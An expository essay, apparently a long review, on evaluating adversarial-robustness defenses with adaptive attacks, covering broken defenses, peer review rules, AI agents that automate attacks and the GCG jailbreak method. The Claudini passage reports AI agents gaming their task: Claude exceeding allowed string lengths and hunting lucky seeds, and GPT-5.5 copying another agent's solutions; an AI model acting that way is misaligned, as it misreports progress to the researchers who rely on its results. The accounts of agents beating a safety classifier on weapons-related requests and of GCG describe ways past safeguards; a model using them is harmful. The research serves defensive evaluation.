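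A break of a single defense more often appears as a short note. Examples include Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper on defensive distillation and Carlini's 2024 note on a defense called Sabre. Other papers propose a new attack or test and break published defenses to show that it works, as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack. Readers learn less about each defense from such a paper, because it can't explain in detail why each of dozens of models failed.

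### Conventions

The most important convention is to attack a defense under its own threat model. Tramèr and colleagues told their referees that all thirteen defenses assumed a white-box attacker and that every attack used the perturbation bound from the original paper.

Attackers also usually contact the defense's inventors, who can point out a wrong setting or a mistake in the attack. If the inventors agree that the attack works, readers don't have to decide whom to believe. A NeurIPS referee of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues listed this correspondence among its strengths.

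The third convention is to release the code. Carlini and colleagues also put the records of their AI agents' attempts online, including the failures, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. Defense papers have been harder to check. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different defense papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46. Most of the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

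### How the genre won acceptance

The obfuscated gradients paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won a best paper award at ICML in 2018. It also introduced BPDA and a way to diagnose gradient masking, so the award doesn't show that a paper could succeed just by breaking defenses. The study of thirteen defenses, which NeurIPS accepted in 2020, is better evidence of that because it used only known techniques. NeurIPS also published the referee reports.

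One referee found the significance of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues hard to judge. Earlier papers had already shown that defenses fail against stronger attacks, and Carlini and others had written guidance on testing them. The paper had also broken most of its thirteen target defenses with existing techniques, such as BPDA, EOT or projected gradient descent with new settings.

Another referee, a security researcher, thought the paper important because it showed "the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". This referee complained instead that the paper did not state precisely what the attacker could see in each case. Without that, the referee wrote, security researchers would not take the paper seriously.

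Tramèr and colleagues answered that breaking the defenses with existing techniques was a strength, because new techniques would have suggested that researchers lacked the tools to test defenses properly. They wrote that in 2017 and 2018, people proposing defenses did lack the tools and the motivation for strong adaptive attacks. By 2020 the tools were well known and most of the thirteen papers claimed to follow best practice, yet their evaluations still failed. They found that researchers were using good tools badly, a problem that another new attack would not have fixed.

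The skeptical referee wrote afterwards that the reply had resolved the concerns about earlier work. The referee had also suggested dropping some defenses and presenting only the most interesting ones in full. That would have made the paper easier to read, but readers could have suspected the researchers of leaving out defenses that withstood the attacks. By 2025, papers that break defenses were respectable enough for ICML to select *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, for an oral presentation.

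### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The break of one recent defense itself contained a serious error, which the defense's inventor found.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defense that needs no adversarial training. It gives the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and color changes. The idea comes partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye. The defense also takes a separate prediction from each of several layers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the network's final answer from "dog" to "car", predictions from the earlier layers mostly stay "dog".

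A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest resulting score from all of that label's scores. It then takes the median score for each label, though the released code takes the third highest.

Suppose two layers score "dog" at 2 and "car" at 0, and an attacker has pushed a third layer to 0 for "dog" and 10 for "car". The averages are 1.3 for "dog" and 3.3 for "car", so the one corrupted layer makes "car" win. With CrossMax, the scores for "dog" become 0, 0 and −10, and those for "car" become −2, −2 and 0. The middle scores are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

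Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with ε = 8. With some adversarial training added, these rose to 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the records at the time by about 5 and 9 points. They also showed that attacks on their model produce changes that people can recognize. An attack that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" produces something like a cat. Robust models often have this property, so it seemed to be independent evidence that the model was robust.

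In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr posted the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which put the defense's robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that this figure was wrong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack while tracking the size of the changes, and got different results. He then read the attackers' code, which was in a private repository, and found the bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the previous round's image by up to 8 brightness levels, when the limit should have been measured from the original image. After four rounds the total change had reached about 30 levels, and after 20 it could reach 160.

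Zhang agreed by email on December 10, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. In the corrected version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) admit the error at the start and add results from a second group that had been attacking the same defense. The table shows the accuracy that remained under each attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
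| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, using a copy of the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each image, including the second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then trying those examples on the real defense. CrossMax had been masking the gradients. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* recommends a test that would have revealed the problem earlier. When Zhang and colleagues ran it by planting adversarial examples, the original attack passed only 60% of the time.

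These figures come from 100 images per dataset and vary by two or three points between runs. They also apply to the model produced by the public code, which is weaker than the best one in the original paper. Fort tested a larger version on CIFAR-100 under the correct bound and reported preliminary accuracy above 20%. The two results are compatible because the models differ, and both imply that the first break was exaggerated.

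Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of labels. Most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. The bound on changes to an image is meant to keep the right answer the same, so it has failed if a permitted change alters what people see. But two images are very little evidence, especially when the audience had to choose from a few labels. Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in some of their own adversarial examples but not in others.

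They concluded from their bug that the attack program should save its final images, and that a separate program should check them against the originals and the real defense. They also thanked Fort for finding the mistake.

### Easy targets

Attackers can choose their targets, and they may prefer weak ones. Carlini (2023) says in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* that he chose the defense AI-Guardian because a leading security conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". Breaking such a defense provides evidence about the conference's standards, but little about how robust a typical defense is.

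Carlini also wrote that researchers publish hundreds of defenses every year. Thirty or so broken defenses are few by comparison, and most defenses have probably never faced an attack by a determined outsider. Researchers who fail to break a defense also have less reason to write a paper about it. For both reasons, the number of published breaks can't give a failure rate. The studies that decided in advance which defenses to attack are much better evidence of that rate, as is Croce and Hein's test of AutoAttack on dozens of models.

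### Criticism and construction

Another objection is that the genre rewards criticism more than construction. According to Carlini, breaking a published defense typically takes only a few hours. But if academics give little credit for breaking a single defense, researchers also have little incentive to check just one. They have more incentive to break several and find something the defenses have in common, which is more useful to people who build them.

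A more serious worry is that a careless break could lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training came from researchers returning to ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. They also thought that the multi-resolution idea in *Ensemble everything everywhere* had promise for generating images and interpreting models, even though the defense was weak. If Fort had not checked their code, readers might have continued to believe that the defense provided no robustness at all.

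### The fate of papers after a break

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers proposing broken defenses later received a correction or retraction, or how often other papers still cite those defenses as if they worked. Retraction suits few of these papers, because the researchers usually reported accurate results for the attacks they ran. Their mistake was to conclude that no better attack existed. A notice linking the paper to the later result would be better.

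RobustBench does something similar for the models it lists, but it leaves out many of the unusual designs that adaptive attacks break. Elsewhere, readers have to find the break themselves. Someone who reads only the August 2024 paper on *Ensemble everything everywhere* sees robust accuracies of 72% and 48% and does not learn of the attack. The corrected attack paper states on its first page that its authors had made a mistake.

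Some new defenses reuse ideas that have already been broken. Zhang and colleagues noted that one such defense extended several failed approaches, including random changes to the input and combining a network's inner layers. They didn't object to reusing these ideas, but they thought a new defense that does so needs especially strong evidence.

### AI-Guardian and GPT-4

AI-Guardian was also the subject of an early experiment in having AI write the attacks. The defense relies on a secret. Its inventors trained a public classifier f to label ordinary images correctly, and to give systematically wrong labels when an image contains a secret pattern. To classify an image safely, the owner adds the pattern and then translates the label back:

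$$g(x) = P^{-1}\left(f\left(M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z\right)\right)$$

The mask M determines which pixels the pattern Z replaces, and P is the secret reshuffling of the labels. An attacker can study f and query g, but does not know M, Z or P. The inventors reported 98% robustness.

Carlini recovered all three secrets. Changing a pixel that the pattern covers has no effect on the output, so testing the pixels one at a time reveals the mask. This takes 785 queries for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. The attacker can infer the reshuffling from the public classifier, because each digit turns into its secret partner more easily than into any other label. The attacker can then adjust a guessed pattern until a copy of the defense gives the same outputs as the real one. These steps succeeded on all 100 test models Carlini trained. Using the secrets, the attack reduced the defense's robustness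 to 8%.

The original paper's results should have raised suspicion. Attacks reportedly succeeded less than 15% of the time even when they could replace the central 90% of the image, and less than 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by twice its full range. An attack allowed changes that large is effectively unbounded and should always succeed. The inventors shared their code with Carlini and acknowledged that his attack worked.

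Carlini devised the attack, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote all the code from his instructions. The full transcript includes several failed attempts, which Carlini blamed on his own bad ideas rather than on the model. He was sure he could have written the code faster by hand.

### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* replaces the human researcher with an AI agent. The agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defense. It may use any method and any amount of computation. A defense counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half.

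Carlini and colleagues collected defenses by narrowing more than 600,000 papers down to the 46 whose code they could run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 from a Google self-study course, which presents known defenses in clean, simple code. The table shows the share of each group that the agents broke, including the later results that Carlini and colleagues published at ICML in July 2025.

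| Attacker | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Part of the gap came from software incompatibility rather than security. In the March 2025 experiments, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks.

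Carlini and colleagues split the attack into four steps to see where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. It made a single-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack work on 11. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix, and giving it a published paper that had already broken the defense didn't help much.

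These agents were therefore mostly getting standard attacks to run on messy code, and were not yet designing adaptive attacks like those BPDA made possible. Carlini and colleagues also warn that beating a defense in the benchmark doesn't definitively break the published version, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings. Current models would probably score much higher.

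### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026), by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, describes agents that invent attack algorithms against language models. These algorithms search for a short string of text that makes a model produce a chosen output. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 existing attacks. It writes a new one, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, studies the result and tries again, with little human involvement.

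In one experiment, the agents attacked an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They developed their attacks on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested those attacks on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. The best existing attack succeeded on 48%, while the agents' best attacks from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

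The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections. The best new attack succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older attack after extensive tuning. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported the same 100% for the new attack but only 56% for the best older one. On the safety classifier, they reported 40% for the new attacks and at most 10% for the older ones. The size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on the test settings and on how well researchers tune the older attacks.

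The agents mostly combined parts of existing attacks and adjusted their settings. They did far worse without the library of earlier attacks. They also sometimes cheated. In one run, after about 95 attempts, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its training score improved, but the attack didn't get better on new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent using the same computers.

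Panfilov and colleagues call this an automated form of adaptive attack, which is only partly right. The attacks on the safety classifier fit the description, because the agents developed them against that model. But the agents developed the attack on Meta-SecAlign using unrelated models and random target outputs, without any knowledge of the defense. Meta-SecAlign therefore failed against a stronger general attack rather than an adaptive one.

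### When breaking a defense becomes cheap

In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an AI's attempt to break one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At those prices, researchers can have an AI attack their own defense before they publish it. Panfilov and colleagues want this to become the minimum test, and argue that a defense that fails it can't credibly be called robust.

Researchers have started to package such attacks for others to use. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates prompt injections and adapts them to each defense. In one set of tests, five defenses kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero, but the adapted injections got past all of them except Progent, which controls the agent's actions. Researchers who propose defenses now use such tools to test their own work. *APEX* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.4 to optimize attacks separately against each defense it compares, including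 its own.

A packaged attack can still be a weak test. *CoDeL* (2026) reports that AutoDojo's attacks succeeded only 8.1% of the time against its defense, compared with 18.9% against the next best defense. But AutoDojo builds on AgentDojo, the test environment in which the developers had trained the defense. Widely used tools such as AutoAttack also encourage developers to overfit their defenses to them, and developers still decide how long the automated attacker runs and which model it uses.

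If attacks took little effort, another paper breaking a single defense would hardly be worth publishing unless it explained something new. Papers that compare many defenses under equally strong attacks would still be valuable, as would careful reports of defenses that survive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for defenses that monitor an agent's actions, and states in advance that the result will be worth knowing whether the defenses break or hold. That commitment would help because few failed attempts to break a defense are published.

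Checking would also take up more of the work. An agent that exceeds the perturbation bound, as Zhang's code did by accident, or cheats, as Claude did in *Claudini*, can produce false breaks as easily as real ones. The separate checking program that Zhang and colleagues recommend would automatically catch changes to an image that exceed the bound. Someone would still have to confirm that the agent had attacked the real defense with sensible settings, and for many published defenses, that means first getting the code to run.

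## How far peer review enforces the expectation

All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. The researchers chose accepted papers because acceptance meant that independent reviewers had considered the work sound.

The main conferences appear to have no written rule requiring adaptive attacks. These attacks have become common in published papers anyway, which may be because reviewers habitually ask for them or because researchers follow what others do. Even so, reviewers have accepted many adaptive attacks that were too weak.

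### Guidance for authors and reviewers

Carlini (2018) based *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* on advice he had given in a talk at ICML. His main recommendation was to try to break the specific defense a paper proposes. He considered an evaluation that omits this fundamentally flawed, even if it does everything else.

He explained why with a toy cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone can break it by moving the letters back 13 places. Suppose the inventor switches to 14 places and reports that the known attack no longer works. The report is true, but the new cipher is no more secure, because the attacker can move the letters back 14 places. The inventor could go on like this for a very long time by using other letter substitutions as well as shifts, since there are about 4 × 10²⁶ of them and nearly all would defeat the previous attack.

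Carlini added that stopping known attacks was no longer an achievement. By 2018 more than 200 papers had proposed defenses, and well over half of those defenses already worked against an attacker who used only existing methods. He also objected to what he called the most common comparison in the literature, between a new defense that scores 90% against fixed attacks and an older one that scores 10% against adaptive attacks.

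The rest of the advice was that researchers should run at least 1,000 steps of a gradient attack, since any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. They should start from at least ten random points, add several gradient-free attacks, and try a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images. Carlini later marked the page as out of date and referred readers to the longer 2019 guidance.

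Carlini and colleagues wrote that guidance for reviewers as well as inventors of defenses. The nine authors included Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and Mądry, whose adversarial training had withstood the attacks of 2018. Their checklist sorts mistakes by severity. The table gives the main items from the most serious group, mistakes that can invalidate a whole evaluation.

| What to do | Why |
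|---|---|
| State a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works | Nobody can test the claim without one |
| Run adaptive attacks on the full defense, with a new loss if necessary | Researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defenses |
| Release the code and trained model, with a single command that classifies an image | A short paper can't specify every detail, and others need the code to find subtle mistakes |
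| Report accuracy without an attack | Where attacks are rare, a defense that causes many ordinary errors may not be worth having |
| Check that many-step attacks beat single-step ones, and that a larger bound helps the attacker | If not, something is wrong with the attack |
| Plot the attack's success against the size of the bound, up to 100% | Any model fails if the changes are large enough, so a curve that levels off early points to a faulty attack |
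| Compare attacks image by image | An average can hide images on which a weaker attack succeeds and the adaptive one fails |

For a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, the guidance also recommends a curve showing how many clean images the defense rejects at each setting. Otherwise a paper could report excellent detection for a model that also rejects half of all clean images.

The next items apply to many defenses but not all. Researchers should try an attack that sees only the model's final label, because a defense has fewer ways to interfere with it by accident. They should repeat any attack that defeated a similar defense. If a defense is supposed to be general, they should test it on rotated, shifted and noisy images.

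The last group covers special cases. For example, a researcher who invents a new attack should first try it on a defense that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new defense is weak evidence that the new defense is robust.

Carlini and colleagues called the items on their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and noted that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including Mądry's, did not meet all of them. The first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaws it would have exposed, so the list is a good record of past mistakes but not a definition of a good evaluation.

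Carlini and colleagues released "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" as a living document. They put the source files online, invited others to contribute, and expected the common mistakes to change over time. The version dated February 18, 2019, predates AutoAttack and the study of thirteen defenses. Its checklist therefore has no item for the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues later found most often, which was reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier defense without adapting it again, although its general advice warns against running existing attacks unchanged.

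### What the conferences require

This guidance is binding only if a conference adopts it. The main security conferences that publish defenses are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), ACM CCS and USENIX Security. A smaller one, IEEE SaTML, is devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning. The table compares the calls for papers from S&P (2027), USENIX Security (2027), ACM CCS (2026) and SaTML (2025), and the 2026 reviewer instructions from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. None of these documents mentions adaptive attacks by name.

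| Conference | Threat model | Code and other materials |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | No rule | Strongly encouraged |
| CCS, machine learning track | Required, unless the authors justify leaving it out | Required within three days of submission, or an explanation |
| USENIX Security | Papers "should" have one | Required within three days of submission, or an explanation |
| SaTML | No rule | No rule |
| ICLR | No rule | Reviewers need not read supplementary material |
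| NeurIPS | No rule | Not covered in these guidelines |
| ICML | No rule | Reviewers may read supplementary material but need not |

SaTML is the most surprising case, because new defenses are one of its main topics. Its organizers ask reviewers to judge relevance, novelty, quality of execution and presentation, as almost any conference would, but set no specific test for defenses. The short call for IEEE SaTML 2026 lists the same topics and sets no such test either.

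CCS comes closest to a rule requiring adaptive attacks. Papers in its machine learning track must describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. The organizers also want the evaluation linked to the threat model. If the threat model assumes the attacker fully knows the defense, an evaluation that uses only attacks that aren't adapted to it fails this requirement.

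Authors choose their own threat model, however. They could assume an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defense, as FPT-Noise did in 2025, and then test the defense in that setting. The evaluation would match the threat model and contain no adaptive attack. CCS asks for threat models that could plausibly occur in practice, so a reviewer could still reject the assumption, but would have to argue that it is implausible, with no specific rule to cite.

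The threat model note from USENIX Security uses almost the same four headings. Both conferences ask about the generality and practicality "of the attack", so they seem to have had mainly attack papers in mind. Neither asks people who propose a defense how they tried to break it.

At the machine learning conferences, reviewers have to rely on general standards. ICML asks whether the experiments are well designed and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses, and it lists weak evaluation among the reasons to reject a paper. NeurIPS asks whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer who knows the history of broken defenses can easily reject a paper with no adaptive attack on these grounds, but one who doesn't may consider the experiments excellent if a clear table shows high accuracy against five standard attacks.

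There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules general. These conferences cover whole fields, and a reviewer guide that named the right test for every kind of paper would be very long. Broad wording also lets reviewers adjust as attacks improve. But it also makes enforcement depend on which reviewers a paper gets.

Some general reviewing rules also make breaks easier to overlook. ICLR does not require authors to compare their work with papers available only as preprints, and it excuses them for not knowing about those papers. That is fair for most research, but many breaks of individual defenses first appear as short preprints. Authors could therefore build on an idea that someone has already broken without violating the rules.

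NeurIPS now has a category for negative results, but a paper that breaks a defense may do better in the general category, where new insight from testing existing methods counts as original work. The negative results category requires a surprising result, and so many defenses have been broken that another break is rarely surprising.

### What reviewers ask for

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks had become "the de facto standard for evaluating defenses". They are well placed to know, but there seems to be no systematic count of how often reviewers ask for an adaptive attack or reject a paper that lacks one. The NeurIPS referee who complained about the low quality of accepted defense papers clearly accepted the standard and thought other reviewers did not apply it.

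More of the peer review record is becoming public. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and S&P prints a short meta-review with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors may add a reply. Counting requests for adaptive attacks in these meta-reviews can easily be misleading, because a committee member removes a concern once the authors have dealt with it. If reviewers ask for an adaptive attack and the authors run it, the request may not appear in the published version, so the requests that remain are those the authors did not satisfy.

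Reviewers also have limited scope to request new experiments. S&P has no conditional acceptance, so the committee judges a paper as submitted, apart from new material that reviewers explicitly request during the rebuttal. CCS gave authors three or four days to answer reviews in 2026. That may be enough to run an existing attack for longer, but it leaves very little time to design a new one, debug it and check that it has converged. But CCS can ask for a minor revision with small additional experiments, and SaTML gave authors two weeks in 2024 to talk with reviewers and revise the paper.

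SaTML also requires authors whose paper was rejected by another conference to attach the old reviews and explain how they responded. This could help because the new reviewers will see any earlier request for an adaptive attack. Without such a rule, authors can resubmit the same paper elsewhere and hope the new reviewers don't ask for one.

### What published defenses do

The clearest evidence about practice comes from studies that each broke several defenses. According to the authors' talk about the 2020 study, adaptive attacks had been used in 0 of the 10 papers proposing the defenses in the 2017 sample, 2 of 7 in the 2018 sample and 9 of 13 in the 2020 sample.

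The talk's count of nine in thirteen is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract and introduction. The abstract says that the thirteen defenses fell "despite attempting to perform evaluations using adaptive attacks", which suggests that all thirteen papers had attempted such evaluations, and the introduction says "almost all". The count fits the sections on individual defenses better, since they describe at least three papers with no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, which leaves at most ten. The most likely explanation is that the abstract includes any effort to go beyond standard attacks, while the talk counts only attacks aimed at the particular defense.

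The attackers also chose the three samples in different ways. Selection alone can't explain such a large rise, but 69% can't be taken as the rate for all defenses published around 2020.

Some papers still evaluate defenses without adaptive attacks. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues found recent test-time defenses whose inventors had attacked only the underlying classifier. Since 2020, the more common problem has been that reviewers accept adaptive evaluations that later turn out to be weak. A reviewer can quickly see whether a paper has a section on adaptive attacks, but needs much more knowledge and time to judge whether the attack suits the defense.

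Privacy defenses have the same problem. Many of them try to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr re-tested five such defenses in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) and found that the original evaluations had used weak attacks not adapted to the defense, and had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five did better than well-tuned differentially private training, an older method that the original papers had mostly not compared against properly.

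The original papers had also averaged attack accuracy over everyone in the data. Suppose an attack identifies 10 people out of 10,000 with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, which is close to chance, even though ten people have lost their privacy completely. Aerni and colleagues therefore measured leakage for the most vulnerable records.

### Sabre

The best-documented recent failure of peer review in this area is the acceptance of *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) at S&P 2024. *Sabre* proposed a defense that filters an input's frequencies to remove adversarial noise and then reconstructs the input. Defenses that clean or rebuild the input already had a poor record, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken several of them in 2018.

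In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini found serious flaws in the published evaluation of the Sabre defense, including clear signs of gradient masking. He traced the masking to a bug in the evaluation code, and fixing that one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

Diallo and Patras responded by changing the defense, adding a component that their paper had not described. The new version contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought its robust accuracy below baseline levels. After Carlini posted his findings on May 6, 2024, they changed the defense again. He brought its robust accuracy back to 0% by disabling one line of code during the attack.

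One line of code can have such a large effect. For example, an evaluation program (not Sabre's) might convert each image to a format through which gradients cannot pass. The attack would receive a gradient of zero and leave the image unchanged. The program would then classify the clean image correctly and record a successful defense. It would finish without crashing, and the final table would show robust accuracy almost as high as ordinary accuracy.

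*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* separates the flaws visible in the Sabre paper from those that only the code or its inventors could reveal. Reviewers could not have found the bug by reading the paper, and one component did not exist yet at the time of review. But they could have noticed the signs of gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues had listed six years earlier and most of which the 2019 checklist repeats. A reviewer who saw these signs could have asked Diallo and Patras to explain the results before recommending acceptance.

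The signs are easier to see for someone who already suspects that a defense is broken, and Carlini has far more practice than a typical reviewer. But S&P had accepted another such defense, AI-Guardian, the year before Sabre. We can infer little about the typical paper there from two hand-picked cases, but they show that a defense can get into one of the most selective conferences in computer security with results that should have raised questions.

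### Would code rules have helped?

Reviewers might have found Sabre's bug if they had received its evaluation code and read it closely. CCS and USENIX Security now make such a check possible for most papers. CCS lets reviewers use the code in judging a paper, and they may reject the paper if missing materials prevent them from evaluating its main contribution. USENIX Security also makes acceptance conditional on authors publishing whatever they legally and safely can.

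Other conferences leave more to the authors. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy encourages authors to supply code with a submission, but its formal check of code comes after acceptance and is voluntary. The NDSS Symposium, another large security conference, encourages authors to release their code and submit it for a check once their paper is accepted.

These formal checks would probably not have caught the mistake. They test whether the code is available, runs and reproduces the paper's results. A buggy evaluation can pass all three, because the bug produces the same wrong figure every time.

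Access to a defense's code is not enough unless someone uses it to attack the defense. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied, either publicly or on request, yet all thirteen papers had passed peer review. Reviewers at CCS may use the code but are not required to run it, and they are reviewing several other papers at the same time.

Rules about code probably help more after publication than during review. Athalye and colleagues spent most of their time in 2018 rebuilding other people's defenses, while Carlini could find Sabre's bug in the original repository. Much published defense code no longer works, so a rule that code must stay available and must run would make such corrections faster.

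CCS and USENIX Security also forbid authors to update their code after the upload deadline. This fits the definition of an adaptive attack well, because the attacker is supposed to target a finished defense. Sabre's inventors changed their defense each time it was broken. They were entitled to improve it, but a repaired version is a new defense, and the original paper's acceptance is no evidence that the new version works.

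A more direct remedy would be to require evidence that the attack can succeed at all. Authors could run the attack on the same model with the defense removed, or on a version of the model with planted adversarial examples. A reviewer could check the result in a minute without reading any code, although a dishonest or careless author could still report a wrong result.

### Objections to stricter enforcement

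If conferences made the 2019 checklist compulsory, authors might satisfy each item in the easiest way and stop thinking about how to break their defense. Carlini and colleagues, who wrote the checklist, feared this, and authors have already treated the five signs of gradient masking this way. Researchers can also run an "adaptive attack" in name only, for example by using EOT on a defense whose distortion isn't random.

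NeurIPS has tried to encourage honest answers in the general checklist that authors fill in for every paper. In its guidance for one of its tracks, it tells reviewers that answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason for rejection and that authors should be rewarded for admitting limitations. This makes honesty less risky, but it also means that an author can admit to skipping an important test with little penalty.

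The objection is strong when reviewers use a checklist to approve papers, but much weaker when they use one to find faults. A defense that passes every item may still be worthless, but if an attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single large step, the evaluation has a problem. Sabre's reviewers would have done better following a checklist mechanically than using none.

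No set of experiments can rule out every attack, so a reviewer can always ask for another. The guidance makes this worse. Carlini wrote in 2018 that authors must show every attack that might work to be ineffective, and the 2019 paper repeats the demand. Nobody could meet this demand if it were taken literally. A hostile reviewer could use it to block any defense, and an honest inventor can't know when to stop testing.

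Asking the authors to "try stronger attacks" gives them no reason to expect that any result will be enough. Two existing rules could help. ICLR lets reviewers ask for additional experiments only if these are limited in scope and check results already in the paper. ICML tells reviewers to ask questions whose answers would probably change their assessment, and to explain how. A reviewer making a fair request under these rules might point out that a defense makes random choices and the attack uses only one draw per step. The reviewer would then ask for the same attack with 40 draws per step, and promise a higher score if accuracy hardly falls.

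The drawback of this rule is that reviewers who can name a specific weakness are often the ones who could break the defense themselves. Others may suspect that an evaluation is inadequate without knowing which attack is missing. They can still ask the authors to explain why their attack suits the defense, which takes little effort and often reveals whether the authors have thought about it.

**There are too many papers.** Carlini used to keep a list of papers on adversarial examples. A page at Waseda University now continues it, using a program trained on the 13,697 papers in the original. Between mid-September 2025 and September 1, 2026, the program picked out 2,806 new papers, about eight a day. This figure is rough because the program includes any paper it scores as at least 40% likely to belong, and it covers attacks, surveys and poisoned training data as well as defenses.

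If only one in five papers in the field proposes a defense, that is still about 560 defenses a year. If an expert could test one properly in a day, which is optimistic when the code doesn't run, testing a year's defenses would take more than two years of full-time work. Peer review has thousands of reviewers, but few have ever broken a defense. Stricter rules would not add reviewers with that experience, and may only make papers longer if reviewers cannot apply them.

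AI agents that attack defenses could relieve the shortage, but confidentiality rules limit their use. CCS forbids reviewers to upload any part of a submission, including its code, to a public AI service. ICML assigns each reviewer either a policy that bans language models entirely or one that allows them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. A conference that wanted automated attacks on submissions would have to run them on a system it controls, or ask submitters to run them and provide the full logs.

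## What changes when the model is a language model

Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections need to be tested with adaptive attacks as much as image defenses do, but such attacks are harder to design and evaluate for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers moved from classifiers to language models. They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken many of the image defenses.

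### Searching through text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between two tokens. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it poorly predicts the effect of swapping one token for another. The number of options is also enormous. Llama 2, a model from Meta, has a list of about 32,000 tokens, so an attacker who adds 25 tokens to a request can choose from more than 10¹¹² strings.

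The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If x is the full input and y* is the agreeing opening, the attack minimizes

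$$L(x) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x)$$

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for every token in the string. It then runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The gradient only shortens the list of candidates, so the attack has to try them to find out which ones help.

GCG got Vicuna, an open model, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. Attack strings developed on open models worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude.

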